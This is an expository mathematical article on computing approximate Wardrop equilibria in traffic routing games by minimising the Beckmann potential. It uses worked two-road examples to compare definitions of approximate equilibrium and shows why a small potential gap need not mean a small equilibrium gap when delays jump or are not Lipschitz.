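# Computing approximate Wardrop equilibria by minimising a convex potential

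## Routing games, Wardrop equilibrium and how to measure an error

A routing game is a mathematical model of traffic. Very many drivers share a network of roads, each driver picks a route, and every road gets slower as it fills. Planners use the model to estimate how a new bridge, an extra lane or a toll would change journey times, and telecommunications researchers use it for data traffic. The model predicts a Wardrop equilibrium, a pattern of traffic in which no driver could save time by changing route. An equilibrium can be found by minimising a convex function called the potential. A computer usually stops a little short of the minimum, so some drivers may still have a reason to switch, and the computed delays or amounts of traffic on the roads may be wrong.

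### The model

The network is a directed graph whose nodes are junctions and whose edges are one-way stretches of road. Each origin-destination pair i has a fixed demand d_i, the amount of traffic that must get from that origin to that destination. The total demand D is the sum of all the d_i. Each edge e has a delay function l_e(x), the time it takes to cross e when x units of traffic use it. In the basic model these functions are continuous, nonnegative and nondecreasing, and the delay on an edge depends only on the traffic on that edge.

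Each driver controls a negligible share of the traffic, so one driver's change of route does not change any delay. Demand can also split in any proportion (for example, a road can carry 29.5 cars).

A path flow gives each route P an amount of traffic f_P. It is feasible if no amount is negative and the amounts on each pair's routes add up to that pair's demand. The edge flow f_e is the sum of f_P over all routes P that pass through edge e, and the delay on a route is the sum of l_e(f_e) over its edges. Different path flows can produce the same edge flows.

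### Wardrop's condition

Wardrop equilibrium comes from *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (Wardrop, 1952), a paper read to British road engineers in January 1952. Planners at the time usually judged a road improvement by guessing the speeds on the new road and then assigning every vehicle to the quickest route. Wardrop pointed out that speed depends on flow, so the redistributed traffic changes the speeds the planners had assumed. He proposed two criteria for how traffic might divide itself among routes. Under the first, all the routes in use take the same time, and a single vehicle on any unused route would take longer. Under the second, the average journey time is as small as possible.

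Wardrop thought his first criterion quite likely in practice, since traffic might settle into a state in which no driver gains by switching routes. He acknowledged that the state of the roads and the comfort of the drive also influence drivers, but left both out because they were too hard to allow for. Nobody had yet studied a real network in enough detail to test the idea.

A feasible flow f̂ is a Wardrop equilibrium if, for any two routes P and Q of the same pair with f̂_P > 0, the delay on P is at most the delay on Q. An unused route may have the same delay as the used ones.

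Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I*, consider fifty drivers choosing between two roads. The first takes 10 + x minutes when x drivers use it, and the second takes 20 + x. If all fifty take the first road, they need 60 minutes, while the empty second road would take 20. If they all take the second, they need 70 minutes, while the first would take 10. The equilibrium has 30 drivers on the first road and 20 on the second, because both roads then take 40 minutes. This does not quite meet Wardrop's second criterion, which is to minimise average travel time. A split of 27.5 and 22.5 would lower the average to 39.75 minutes, but anyone on the second road could then save five minutes by switching.

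*Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) gives the standard result that the equilibrium edge flow is unique when every delay function strictly increases, though the path flow need not be. When some delay functions have flat stretches, the edge flow may not be unique either, but the delays still are. For example, if two parallel roads both take ten minutes at any level of traffic, every split of the drivers between them is an equilibrium.

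### Why exact equilibria are usually out of reach

With linear delay functions, the equilibrium solves a system of linear equations once the routes in use are known, and an algorithm can find it exactly in reasonable time. With curved delay functions, the equilibrium can be irrational, so no finite string of digits gives it exactly. For example, suppose one unit of traffic travels over two roads with delays x² and x. At equilibrium the amount x on the first road satisfies x² = 1 − x, so x = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, study how to set tolls by observing how traffic responds to them. Because equilibria can be irrational, they assume that with polynomial delays each observation yields only an approximate equilibrium.

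The usual algorithms are iterative. One of the simplest, the method of successive averages, moves half of the drivers to the currently quickest routes, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. In the fifty-driver example, Boyles and colleagues start with everyone on the first road. The split then goes to 25/25, 33.3/16.7, back to 25/25, and reaches the equilibrium of 30/20 at the fourth step. Reaching it exactly is luck, and on a large network the method would only get gradually closer.

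There is also a behavioural reason to use approximate equilibria. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, argue that the exact condition is often too strict to describe drivers, who may lack current travel times, see no difference between two nearly equal routes, or stick to a familiar one. On this view, an approximate equilibrium is a better model of behaviour, whereas for someone running an algorithm it is an unfinished computation. Modelling and computation have led to different definitions.

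### The potential, and three properties of functions

The potential of a flow f is

Φ(f) = the sum over all edges e of ∫ l_e(x) dx, taken from x = 0 to x = f_e.

Beckmann and colleagues showed in 1956 that, in the basic model, the Wardrop equilibria are the feasible flows that minimise Φ. Φ is not the total delay. In the fifty-driver example, Φ = 1350 at equilibrium, while the total delay is 50 × 40 = 2000 minutes.

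A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. A point of a convex function that is lowest among its neighbours is lowest everywhere, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally lowest. Φ is convex because the slope of each integral is the delay l_e, which never falls as traffic grows.

That last condition is *monotonicity*. For a single road, it means that more traffic never shortens the delay. For a whole network, it means that for any two flows f and g, the difference in delay times the difference in traffic, summed over all edges, is never negative. When each road's delay depends only on its own traffic, the network condition follows from the single-road condition, since no product in the sum can be negative. The general form is needed for networks in which traffic on one road slows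 another, for instance at a junction. Correa and Stier-Moses note that without monotonicity a minimum of Φ is still an equilibrium, but Φ may have several local minima and the edge flow need not be unique.

A delay function is *K-Lipschitz* if |l_e(x) − l_e(y)| ≤ K|x − y| for all x and y, which puts a ceiling on how steeply the delay can rise. The function 10 + x is 1-Lipschitz: each extra driver adds at most one minute. A delay that jumps at some level of traffic is not Lipschitz for any K, and continuity alone does not help, because √x is continuous and yet rises infinitely steeply at zero. Wardrop himself used a delay of the form b/(1 − x/p), which grows without limit as the traffic x approaches p. It is Lipschitz only as long as the traffic stays some fixed distance below p. (A floor under the steepness, called inverse-continuity, is a separate condition, and a road with a constant delay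 violates it.)

### Four errors in one flow

After one step, the method of successive averages puts 25 drivers on each road, with delays of 35 and 45 minutes.

Its potential is 1375, so the potential gap, Φ(f) minus the minimum, is 25. The equilibrium gap is the drivers' total delay minus what it would be if each had the quickest route at the current delays. This is the sum over edges of f_e·l_e(f_e), minus the sum over pairs of d_i·D_i(f), where D_i(f) is the delay on the quickest route of pair i under f. Here it is 2000 − 50 × 35 = 250 driver-minutes. On each road, the error is 5 minutes in the delay and 5 drivers in the flow.

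The total delay, 2000, happens to be the same as at equilibrium. A correct total is therefore no evidence of a correct flow.

Of these errors, only the equilibrium gap can be computed from the flow itself, with one quickest-route search for each pair. The others depend on the equilibrium, which is unknown. Boyles and colleagues note that the potential gap requires the minimum of Φ, which is not known until the problem is solved, although some algorithms produce lower bounds on it as they run. They also warn against stopping an algorithm when the flows no longer change, because it may be stuck rather than finished.

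Wu and Möhring (2021), in *A sensitivity analysis of the PoA in non-atomic congestion games*, show that the potential gap is never larger than the equilibrium gap. Here the two gaps are 25 and 250. A small equilibrium gap therefore guarantees a small potential gap. Computing an equilibrium by minimising Φ requires the converse, which fails for some delay functions.

### Competing definitions of an approximate equilibrium

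Suppose the example has a third road, a detour that takes 64 minutes however many drivers use it. At equilibrium it stays empty. If 29 drivers take the first road, 19 the second and 2 the detour, the delays are 39, 39 and 64 minutes, so the two drivers on the detour each take 25 minutes longer than the other 48. How far is this flow from equilibrium?

Bhaskar and colleagues define an ε-equilibrium as a feasible flow whose equilibrium gap is at most ε·D, so drivers lose at most ε on average. The gap here is 50 driver-minutes and there are 50 drivers, so ε is one minute. Transport engineers call the gap divided by D the average excess cost.

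Massicot and Langbort (2024), in *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria*, require instead that every route in use take at most ε longer than the quickest. This models drivers who are indifferent to small differences in travel time. Two drivers on the detour are enough to raise ε to 25 minutes.

Cheng and Jiang also look at every route in use, but they compare delays by ratio. The delay on each used route may be at most 1 + ε times the smallest available. Here the ratio is 64/39, so ε is about 0.64.

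Wu and Möhring put a bound on the equilibrium gap itself, without dividing by the demand. For them ε is 50.

| Definition | What ε bounds | Smallest ε for this flow |
|---|---|---|
| Average additive loss | Equilibrium gap divided by total demand | 1 minute |
| Additive loss on every used route | Longest used route minus quickest route | 25 minutes |
| Multiplicative loss on every used route | Longest used route divided by quickest route, minus 1 | 0.64 |
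| Total gap | Equilibrium gap | 50 driver-minutes |

The average and the total differ only by the factor D, so the choice between them matters little, although the total grows with the size of the city. The ratio has no units, which makes it easy to compare across networks, but it depends on parts of the journey that no choice of route can change. If every trip began with the same ten-minute drive, the two drivers on the detour would still lose 25 minutes, but ε would drop from 0.64 to 0.51.

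If every used route is within ε of the quickest, the flow is also an ε-equilibrium in the averaged sense. In the other direction, Wu and Möhring show that no used route can be slower than the quickest by more than the equilibrium gap divided by the smallest flow on any used route. In the example that bound is 50/2 = 25 minutes, which is exactly the loss on the detour. Because the bound divides by the smallest flow, a small gap still allows a large loss on a lightly used route. If the detour carries only 0.02 units of traffic and the rest is balanced over the two main roads, the average loss falls to about 0.01 minutes, while the loss on the worst route is still about 24 minutes.

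The worst-route definition suits minimising Φ poorly for the same reason. Massicot and Langbort prove that if every used route is within ε of the quickest, the potential gap is at most ε·D. Their counterexample to the converse has one unit of traffic and two roads with constant delays of 1 and 2. Moving an amount x onto the slower road raises the potential by only x, but for any positive x some drivers take a full unit of time longer than they need to. An algorithm can therefore get arbitrarily close to the minimum and still do badly by this definition, because a little traffic remains on a bad route.

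The worst-route loss also depends on how traffic is split among routes, which the edge flow does not determine. Suppose a trip has two stages in a row, each with a one-minute road and a two-minute road, and half of the traffic takes each road. If the drivers who take the first fast road also take the second, the routes in use last two and four minutes, and the worst loss is two minutes. If every driver takes one fast road and one slow one, all routes in use last three minutes, and the worst loss is one minute. Both cases have the same edge flow and the same average loss of one minute. Boyles and colleagues therefore consider the worst-route measure ill-suited to algorithms that track only edge flows. They add that, where it can be computed, it is often a few orders of magnitude larger than the average.

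The worst-route definitions are the natural choice for modelling drivers' tolerance, since tolerance is a property of each driver. However, a small ε under these definitions does not guarantee that delays are near their equilibrium values. Cheng and Jiang send one unit of traffic through a chain of ten copies of a two-road network, in which one road has delay x and the other always has delay 1. At equilibrium, everyone takes the first road every time and the trip lasts 10. Suppose instead that each driver takes the constant road exactly once, with a tenth of the traffic doing so at each stage. Every trip then lasts 9.1, which is about 1% longer than the quickest possible route, at 9, but 9% shorter than the trip at equilibrium.

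## Two roads with linear delays: equilibrium as the minimum of a potential

One unit of traffic has to get from A to B by two roads. Road 1 takes 2x hours when an amount x of traffic uses it. Road 2 takes 1 + y hours when an amount y uses it, and x + y = 1. Road 1 takes no time when empty, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic short.

If both roads carry traffic at equilibrium, they must take the same time. So 2x = 1 + (1 − x), which gives x = 2/3, and each road takes 4/3 hours.

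To get the potential, integrate each delay from zero up to the traffic on the road. Road 1 contributes x² and road 2 contributes y + y²/2. With y = 1 − x, this gives

Φ(x) = x² + (1 − x) + (1 − x)²/2.

The derivative of Φ is 2x − 1 − (1 − x) = 3x − 2, which is zero at x = 2/3. The second derivative is 3 everywhere, so this point is the minimum, where Φ = 5/6. The derivative is also the delay on road 1 minus the delay on road 2, so moving a little traffic from the slower road to the faster one lowers Φ.

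Suppose now that the demand is only 0.4. Even with all the traffic on it, road 1 takes 0.8 hours, while the empty road 2 takes 1 hour, so nobody uses road 2. At x = 0.4 the derivative of Φ is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so Φ would keep falling if x could grow further, but x cannot exceed the demand. The minimum therefore lies at the end of the feasible range, where the derivative need not be zero. This corresponds to the part of Wardrop's condition that allows an unused route to be slower than the used ones, and a general proof has to cover this case.

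### The general statement

Suppose every delay function l_e is continuous and nondecreasing. Let F_e(x) be the integral of l_e from 0 to x, so that Φ(f) is the sum of F_e(f_e) over all edges. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the slope of F_e at x is l_e(x).

Adding a little traffic to route P adds the same amount to every edge of P, so Φ rises at a rate equal to the sum of the delays on those edges, which is the delay on P. Moving traffic from P to another route Q changes Φ at the rate (delay on Q) − (delay on P). As Mertikopoulos and Moustakas (2009) point out in *Balancing Traffic in Networks*, a switch therefore saves a driver time exactly when it lowers Φ.

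The main tool is an inequality that holds for any two feasible flows f and h:

Φ(h) − Φ(f) ≥ Σ l_e(f_e)(h_e − f_e), summed over all edges.

We prove this one edge at a time. The difference F_e(h_e) − F_e(f_e) is the integral of l_e from f_e to h_e. If h_e is larger than f_e, the delay between them is at least l_e(f_e), so the integral is at least l_e(f_e)(h_e − f_e). If h_e is smaller, the integral is negative, but the delay is at most l_e(f_e), so the same bound holds. Summing over the edges gives the result. In the two-road example, let f put everyone on road 1 and let h be the equilibrium. The left side is 5/6 − 1 = −1/6. The delays at f are 2 and 1, so the right side is 2·(−1/3) + 1·(1/3) = −1/3, which is lower.

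The proof does not use continuity, so the inequality also holds when a delay jumps. Continuity matters for what follows. For a feasible flow f̂, these three statements are equivalent:

- f̂ minimises Φ over all feasible flows.
- f̂ satisfies the variational inequality: Σ l_e(f̂_e)(h_e − f̂_e) ≥ 0 for every feasible flow h.
- f̂ is a Wardrop equilibrium.

*From the variational inequality to the minimum.* When f = f̂, the right side of the main inequality is at least zero by the variational inequality, so Φ(h) ≥ Φ(f̂) for every feasible h.

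Let f̂ minimise Φ and let h be any feasible flow. For a small fraction s, the flow f̂ + s(h − f̂) still meets every demand, so it is feasible. Φ cannot be lower there than at f̂, so its rate of change at s = 0 is not negative. Because the delays are continuous, this rate is Σ l_e(f̂_e)(h_e − f̂_e), and its being non-negative is the variational inequality.

The variational inequality is equivalent to Wardrop's condition. Suppose every delay is fixed at its value under f̂. The total delay of a flow h is then Σ l_e(f̂_e)h_e, which is also the sum over routes P of h_P times the fixed delay on P. This total is smallest exactly when every pair sends all of its demand along its quickest routes. The variational inequality holds exactly when f̂ attains this minimum, and so exactly when all of its traffic is on quickest routes.

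For example, when road 1 carries 0.7 of the traffic, the delays are 1.4 hours on road 1 and 1.3 hours on road 2. The total delay of this flow is 0.7·1.4 + 0.3·1.3 = 1.37. With the delays held fixed at these values, sending everyone along road 2 would give 1.3. The variational inequality therefore fails by 0.07, which is the equilibrium gap.

Kelly, in *The Mathematics of Traffic in Networks*, proves the link between minimum and equilibrium differently, with Lagrange multipliers. Each multiplier is a penalty per unit of a pair's demand that its routes fail to carry. At the minimum, it equals the delay on the pair's quickest route. Wang, Shao and Wu (2026), in *Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games*, prove the matching result that the smallest value of Φ rises with a pair's demand at a rate equal to that pair's equilibrium delay. In the two-road example, the rate at demand 1 is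 4/3. They confirmed the identity numerically to within a billionth on Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 528 origin-destination pairs.

The variational inequality came later than the potential. According to *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies* (Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney, 2004), Smith arrived at the condition in 1979, and Dafermos recognised it in 1980 as a variational inequality, a type of problem that mathematicians had developed for mechanics. The inequality contains only delays and flows, so it still makes sense for networks that have no potential.

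The argument also extends beyond routes to other choices that consist of a set of edges whose delays add up. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Masiha, Elahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theorem to users who choose trees or round trips.

### Existence and uniqueness

An equilibrium always exists under these conditions. If we exclude routes with cycles, there are finitely many routes, and each carries between zero and d_i units. The feasible flows therefore form a closed and bounded set. Φ is continuous, so some flow in that set minimises it, and that flow is an equilibrium.

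Φ may have more than one minimiser. Suppose f and g both minimise it. Every mixture of f and g is feasible, and by convexity Φ is no higher there than at f and g, so Φ is constant between them. Along this line Φ is a sum of convex functions, one for each edge. If one of them curved upward, none of the others could curve downward to cancel it, so each F_e must be linear between f_e and g_e. Its slope, the delay l_e, is therefore constant there. Wang and colleagues use this argument to show that all equilibria have the same delay on every edge, so every driver's travel time and the total delay are also the same in all of them.

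A strictly increasing delay is not constant on any interval, so f_e and g_e must be equal on every edge with such a delay. If all the delays are strictly increasing, the edge flow is unique.

Equilibrium path flows need not be unique, even when the edge flows are. Suppose the unit of traffic passes through two copies of the two-road network, one after the other, so that there are four routes. At equilibrium, road 1 of each copy carries 2/3 and road 2 carries 1/3. Let a be the amount that takes road 2 both times. Then 1/3 − a takes road 1 and then road 2, another 1/3 − a does the reverse, and 1/3 + a takes road 1 both times. Any a between 0 and 1/3 gives the same edge flows, and every route takes 8/3 hours.

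Mertikopoulos and Moustakas define a network's redundancy as the number of independent ways to reshuffle path flows without changing any demand or edge flow. Here it is 1. Φ is strictly convex in the edge flows, but as a function of the path flows it is constant along every such reshuffling. When delays are strictly increasing, the equilibrium path flows form a convex set whose dimension is at most the redundancy. Mertikopoulos and Moustakas also prove that if each origin-destination pair has at least two routes, the redundancy is at least the number of pairs minus the number of edges. Sioux Falls has 528 pairs and 76 edges, so its redundancy is at least 452. They found that two earlier papers on how drivers learn their routes, by Sandholm in 2001 and by Fischer and Vöcking in 2004, had assumed that the equilibrium was unique whenever delays increase.

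### Where the potential came from

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) introduced the potential in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*. They began the work in 1951 at the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute then in Chicago. The RAND Corporation issued it as a report in 1955, and Yale University Press published it as a book in 1956.

Beckmann and McGuire's *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network* (1955), a shorter paper from the same project, describes the equilibrium without mathematics. Beckmann and McGuire take a road on which 600 vehicles an hour travel at 30 miles per hour. If 700 drivers an hour would choose the road at that speed, traffic builds up and the speed drops. The road is in equilibrium at that speed only if exactly 600 drivers an hour would choose it. The paper's cover is dated October 1955, but Boyce (2003), in *Background, Context and Reaction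 to Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, dates the project's discussion paper to 1953 and the finished formulation to 1954.

They also suggested predicting the effect of a new road by repeatedly finding the quickest routes at the current speeds, putting the traffic on them, and working out the new speeds. They thought that the existence of an equilibrium guaranteed that this process would end, provided the change to the network was not too big.

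In the two-road example, the procedure never ends. With everyone on road 1, the delays are 2 and 1, so everyone moves to road 2. The delays are then 0 and 2, so everyone moves back. Starting close to equilibrium does not prevent this. Suppose roadworks cut the delay on road 2 from 1 + y to 0.9 + y while the traffic is at its old equilibrium. Road 2 now takes 1.23 hours and road 1 takes 1.33, so the procedure sends all the traffic to road 2 and the same cycle starts.

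Each move lowers Φ at first but goes well past the minimum, so moving everyone from road 1 to road 2 raises Φ from 1 to 3/2. The method of successive averages avoids this by moving a smaller share of the traffic each time. The Frank–Wolfe method, which Correa and Stier-Moses describe as the traditional algorithm for this problem, picks the share that lowers Φ the most. Starting with everyone on road 1, it moves a third of the traffic to road 2 and reaches the equilibrium in one step. On a larger network it needs many steps and tends to zigzag near the end.

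The 1955 report contained no algorithm. According to Boyce and colleagues, its three authors knew that one was needed but judged the computers of the day too primitive. The report's model was more general than the one used here, because the number of trips could fall as the roads got slower. Jorgensen independently worked out the version with fixed demand in a 1963 master's thesis.

Boyce (2013), in *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, traces the mathematics to the conditions for a constrained maximum that Kuhn and Tucker had recently derived, and believes this was the first time economists had used them to formulate a new problem. The book reversed the usual order of work in optimisation by starting from a description of behaviour and looking for a function whose minimum would match it. It noted that equilibria in mechanics also solve minimum or maximum problems, which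 had occasionally led to "some speculation about nature's grand design". Eight reviewers praised the book, but according to Boyce and colleagues none of them saw the significance of the network formulation, and more than ten years passed before researchers took it up.

### Why the potential is not the total delay

Φ and the total delay were different in the fifty-driver example, and they differ here too. With two roads the total delay is

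2x² + (1 − x)(2 − x) = 3x² − 3x + 2,

which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it is 1.25. At equilibrium it is 4/3, while Φ is 5/6.

If drivers join a road one after another and we count for each only the delay at the moment of joining, the sum is the integral of l_e, which is the road's term in Φ. Each new driver also slows down everyone already on the road, and Φ leaves out that extra delay. On road 1 at equilibrium, the integral is 4/9, while the total delay is 8/9. Kelly calls Φ "rather strange", since no driver or planner wants to minimise it.

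The total delay is the potential of a different game. Wang and colleagues state this for smooth delays for which x·l_e(x) is convex. The flow with the smallest total delay is then the equilibrium that would result if each edge had the delay l_e(x) + x·l_e′(x), where l_e′ is the slope of l_e. In the example the two new delays are 4x and 1 + 2y, and they are equal at x = 1/2. Kelly reads the extra term as a toll. At x = 1/2, a toll worth 1 hour on road 1 and half an hour on road 2 brings both roads to 2 hours, so no driver has a reason to switch. (The two flows can coincide without tolls. If every delay is a multiple of the same power of the traffic, Φ is a fixed fraction of the total delay, and both have the same minimum.)

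Braess's paradox shows that a new road can raise the total delay at equilibrium while lowering Φ. In Kelly's version, 6 units of traffic choose between two routes, each made up of a link with delay 10y and a link with delay 50 + y. Three units take each route, and every trip lasts 83. A new link with delay 10 + y then connects the midpoints of the two routes. Drivers switch to it until each of the 10y links carries 4 units, and every trip lasts 92. The total delay rises from 498 to 552, while Φ at equilibrium falls from 399 to 386. A new road can never raise the minimum of Φ, because the old flows are all still feasible with the new road empty.

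### The potential gap and the equilibrium gap

Wu and Möhring's result that the potential gap never exceeds the equilibrium gap follows from the main inequality. Let f be any feasible flow and f̂ an equilibrium, and put f̂ in place of h. After a change of sign,

Φ(f) − Φ(f̂) ≤ Σ l_e(f_e)(f_e − f̂_e).

The right side is the total delay of f minus that of f̂, both computed with the delays of f. With these delays fixed, the feasible flow that sends everyone along a currently quickest route has the smallest total. Replacing f̂ with that flow therefore cannot decrease the right side, which then equals the equilibrium gap.

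So Φ(f) minus the equilibrium gap of f is a lower bound on the minimum of Φ, and a computer can calculate it without knowing the equilibrium. Correa and Stier-Moses note that the Frank–Wolfe method uses convexity in this way to decide when to stop. The bound can be poor at first: with everyone on road 1, Φ and the gap are both 1, so the bound is 0, while the true minimum is 5/6. At x = 2/3 + 0.01, the bound is 0.813.

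There is no comparable bound in the other direction. Suppose the flow on road 1 is 2/3 + t, with t > 0. Φ is quadratic, so the potential gap is exactly 1.5t². Road 1 takes 4/3 + 2t hours and road 2 takes 4/3 − t, so each driver on road 1 would save 3t hours by switching. The equilibrium gap is therefore (2/3 + t)·3t = 2t + 3t².

| t | Potential gap | Equilibrium gap | Equilibrium gap divided by potential gap |
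|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.23 | 15 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0203 | 135 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000015 | 0.002003 | 1335 |

The ratio of the equilibrium gap to the potential gap grows without limit as t shrinks, so no constant times the potential gap can bound the equilibrium gap, even with two roads and linear delays.

The two steps of the proof account for the difference between the gaps. The first compares f with f̂ at the delays of f and contributes 3t², only twice the potential gap. The second replaces f̂ by the flow that puts everyone on road 2. At the delays of f, road 2 is quicker by 3t, and f̂ has 2/3 of the traffic on road 1, so this step contributes the remaining 2/3 · 3t = 2t. The flow with everyone on road 2 is far from an equilibrium, since that road would then take 2 hours. The equilibrium gap is still the right measure of incentives, because each driver decides as if nobody else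 will move.

The potential gap does not determine the equilibrium gap. If road 1 carries 0.01 too little traffic instead of 0.01 too much, the potential gap is still 0.00015, but the equilibrium gap is 0.0103 instead of 0.0203. This is because the slower road is now road 2, which carries about half as many drivers as road 1.

In this example both gaps go to zero together. For small t the equilibrium gap is about 1.6 times the square root of the potential gap, so each extra correct digit in the equilibrium gap requires two more in the potential. To bring the equilibrium gap below a thousandth of an hour, an algorithm that tracks only Φ has to get within about 0.0000004 of the minimum. The square root appears because the delays change gradually, by at most 2t when the traffic is off by t. If a delay jumps, the potential of a flow can be arbitrarily close to its minimum while the equilibrium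 gap stays large.

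## A road whose delay jumps: subgradients, and why delays must be Lipschitz

One unit of traffic again travels from A to B and can use two roads. Road 1 takes 1 hour when it carries at most half of the traffic and 3 hours when it carries more. Road 2 always takes 2 hours.

No flow meets Wardrop's condition here. If at most half the traffic uses road 1, that road takes 1 hour, so everyone on road 2 would save an hour by switching. If more than half uses road 1, it takes 3 hours, and its drivers would save an hour by switching to road 2.

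The potential still has a minimum. If x is the amount on road 1, then Φ(x) = 2 − x up to x = 1/2 and Φ(x) = 1 + x above it. The graph is a V with its lowest point at x = 1/2, where Φ = 3/2. The slope jumps there from −1 to +1, so Φ has no derivative at its minimum. The proof that every minimiser is an equilibrium needed that derivative, which is why it assumed continuous delays.

### Slopes at a kink

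A number v is a *subgradient* of a convex function at a point if the line with slope v through the graph at that point never rises above the graph. The *subdifferential* is the set of all subgradients at the point. Where the function is smooth, only the tangent stays below the graph, so the derivative is the only subgradient. At the bottom of the V, every line with a slope between −1 and 1 stays below, so the subdifferential is the whole interval from −1 to 1, which contains 0. A point strictly inside the feasible range minimises a convex function exactly when 0 is a subgradient there.

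For a network, a subgradient of Φ at f is a vector v with one entry per road such that Φ(h) ≥ Φ(f) + v·(h − f) for every feasible h. The inequality for Φ in the previous section has this form, with the current delays as v, and holds even if the delay functions are discontinuous. The vector of current delays is therefore always a subgradient.

Road 1's term in Φ, the integral of its delay, has slope 1 just below x = 1/2 and slope 3 just above, so its subdifferential at x = 1/2 is the interval [1, 3]. Road 2's term has only the slope 2. Since 2 lies in [1, 3], we can assign road 1 a delay of 2 hours at the kink. Both roads then take 2 hours, and Wardrop's condition holds.

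Klimm and Warode (2018), in *Computing all Wardrop Equilibria parametrized by the Flow Demand*, handle jumps with Bernstein and Smith's weaker definition of equilibrium. Under this definition, a flow is an equilibrium if moving a small amount of traffic from any route in use to another always leaves the new route taking at least as long as the old one did. The flow at the kink meets this condition. If a little traffic moves from road 2 to road 1, the delay on road 1 jumps from 1 hour to 3, which is longer than the 2 hours on road 2. Traffic that moves from road 1 to road 2 goes from 1 hour to 2.

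Under this definition, no group of drivers, however small, can gain by switching roads, but a single driver can. At x = 1/2, road 1 takes 1 hour, so a single driver of negligible weight who left road 2 would save an hour. Treating the jump as the limit of a steep climb avoids this defect. Suppose the delay on road 1 rises steadily from 1 to 3 as its traffic grows from 1/2 to 1/2 + δ. Road 1 then carries 1/2 + δ/2 at the ordinary Wardrop equilibrium, and both roads take 2 hours. As δ shrinks to 0, the flow on road 1 tends to 1/2 but its delay stays at 2, a value that the jumping function never takes.

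Klimm and Warode mention that jumps can model roads that switch from free flow to congestion, and hard capacities, where the delay jumps to infinity. Jumps also arise from continuous delays. The modified delays l_e(x) + x·l_e′(x), whose equilibrium has the smallest total delay, jump wherever l_e has a corner.

### The projected subgradient method

The projected subgradient method repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the current delays from the flows, then replaces the result, which may no longer meet the demand, with the nearest feasible flow. With two roads, each step moves traffic from the slower road to the faster one in proportion to the difference in delay, up to all the traffic on the slower road. The method needs only the delays at the current flow, which one can observe without a formula for the delay functions.

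In the example, the delays always differ by one hour, so the step size equals the amount of traffic that moves. Suppose everyone starts on road 1, and the amount moved at step k is 0.3/k.

| Step | Traffic on road 1 | Delay on road 1 (hours) | Potential gap | Equilibrium gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
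| 5 | 0.525 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.525 |
| 6 | 0.465 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.535 |
| 7 | 0.515 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.515 |

The flow approaches 1/2, but the delay on road 1 keeps jumping between 1 and 3 hours. The potential does not fall at every step, because a step can overshoot the kink.

The speed of the method follows from tracking the distance to the minimiser x*. Let g be the delay on road 1 minus the delay on road 2, and let s be the step size. Moving x to x − s·g changes the squared distance to x* by −2s·g·(x − x*) + s²g², and the projection cannot increase the distance to a feasible point. Because g is a subgradient, g·(x − x*) is at least the potential gap. A flow with a large potential gap therefore moves closer to x*, provided s is small. Let R be the initial distance and M a bound on the size of g. Adding up N steps of equal size gives

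average potential gap ≤ R²/(2sN) + sM²/2.

The right side is smallest when s = R/(M√N), where it equals MR/√N. By convexity, the average of the N flows also has a potential gap of at most MR/√N. Reaching a gap of ε therefore takes at most M²R²/ε² steps. In the example, M = 1 and R = 1/2, so reaching a gap of 0.01 takes at most 2500 steps.

The same argument works on any network if R is the distance between flows and M bounds the length of the delay vector. M does not depend on how steeply the delays rise, so a jump does not make the minimum harder to compute.

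*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, credits the method to Shor. It reports that Nemirovski and Yudin proved that no method using only function values and subgradients at the points it tries can improve on the order M²R²/ε². That lower bound concerns problems with many variables, whereas with two roads one could keep halving the interval that contains the kink.

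### What a near-minimum guarantees

At x = 1/2 + t the potential gap is t. Road 1 takes 3 hours, and each of its 1/2 + t drivers would save an hour on road 2, so the equilibrium gap is 1/2 + t. At x = 1/2 − t both gaps are the same, but now the drivers on road 2 would save an hour by switching. Every feasible flow, including the exact minimiser, has an equilibrium gap of at least 1/2, so an algorithm can bring the potential gap down to a billionth while half of the drivers could still save an hour each.

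Making the delay Lipschitz helps only if the constant K is moderate. In the version with the steep climb, K = 2/δ. At x = 1/2 + δ, the potential gap is δ/4 and the equilibrium gap is 1/2 + δ. With δ = 0.001, the potential gap is only 0.00025, but the equilibrium gap is 0.501. On this road, the equilibrium gap is small only if the potential gap is small compared with 1/K.

A delay can be continuous without being Lipschitz, for example if it is infinitely steep at some point. Suppose road 1 takes 2 + √t hours at x = 1/2 + t and 2 − √t hours at x = 1/2 − t. At x = 1/2 + t the potential gap is (2/3)·t^1.5 and the equilibrium gap is (1/2 + t)·√t. As t goes to zero, both gaps vanish, but the equilibrium gap shrinks only like the cube root of the potential gap. Each further correct digit in the equilibrium gap therefore requires three more in the potential, compared with two for linear delays. If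 t^p replaces the square root, it requires 1 + 1/p digits, which is 11 for p = 0.1 and grows without limit as the rise approaches a jump. Continuity is enough to make the equilibrium gap go to zero as the potential gap does, but a bound that depends only on the potential gap and the size of the network needs a limit on the steepness, usually the Lipschitz condition.

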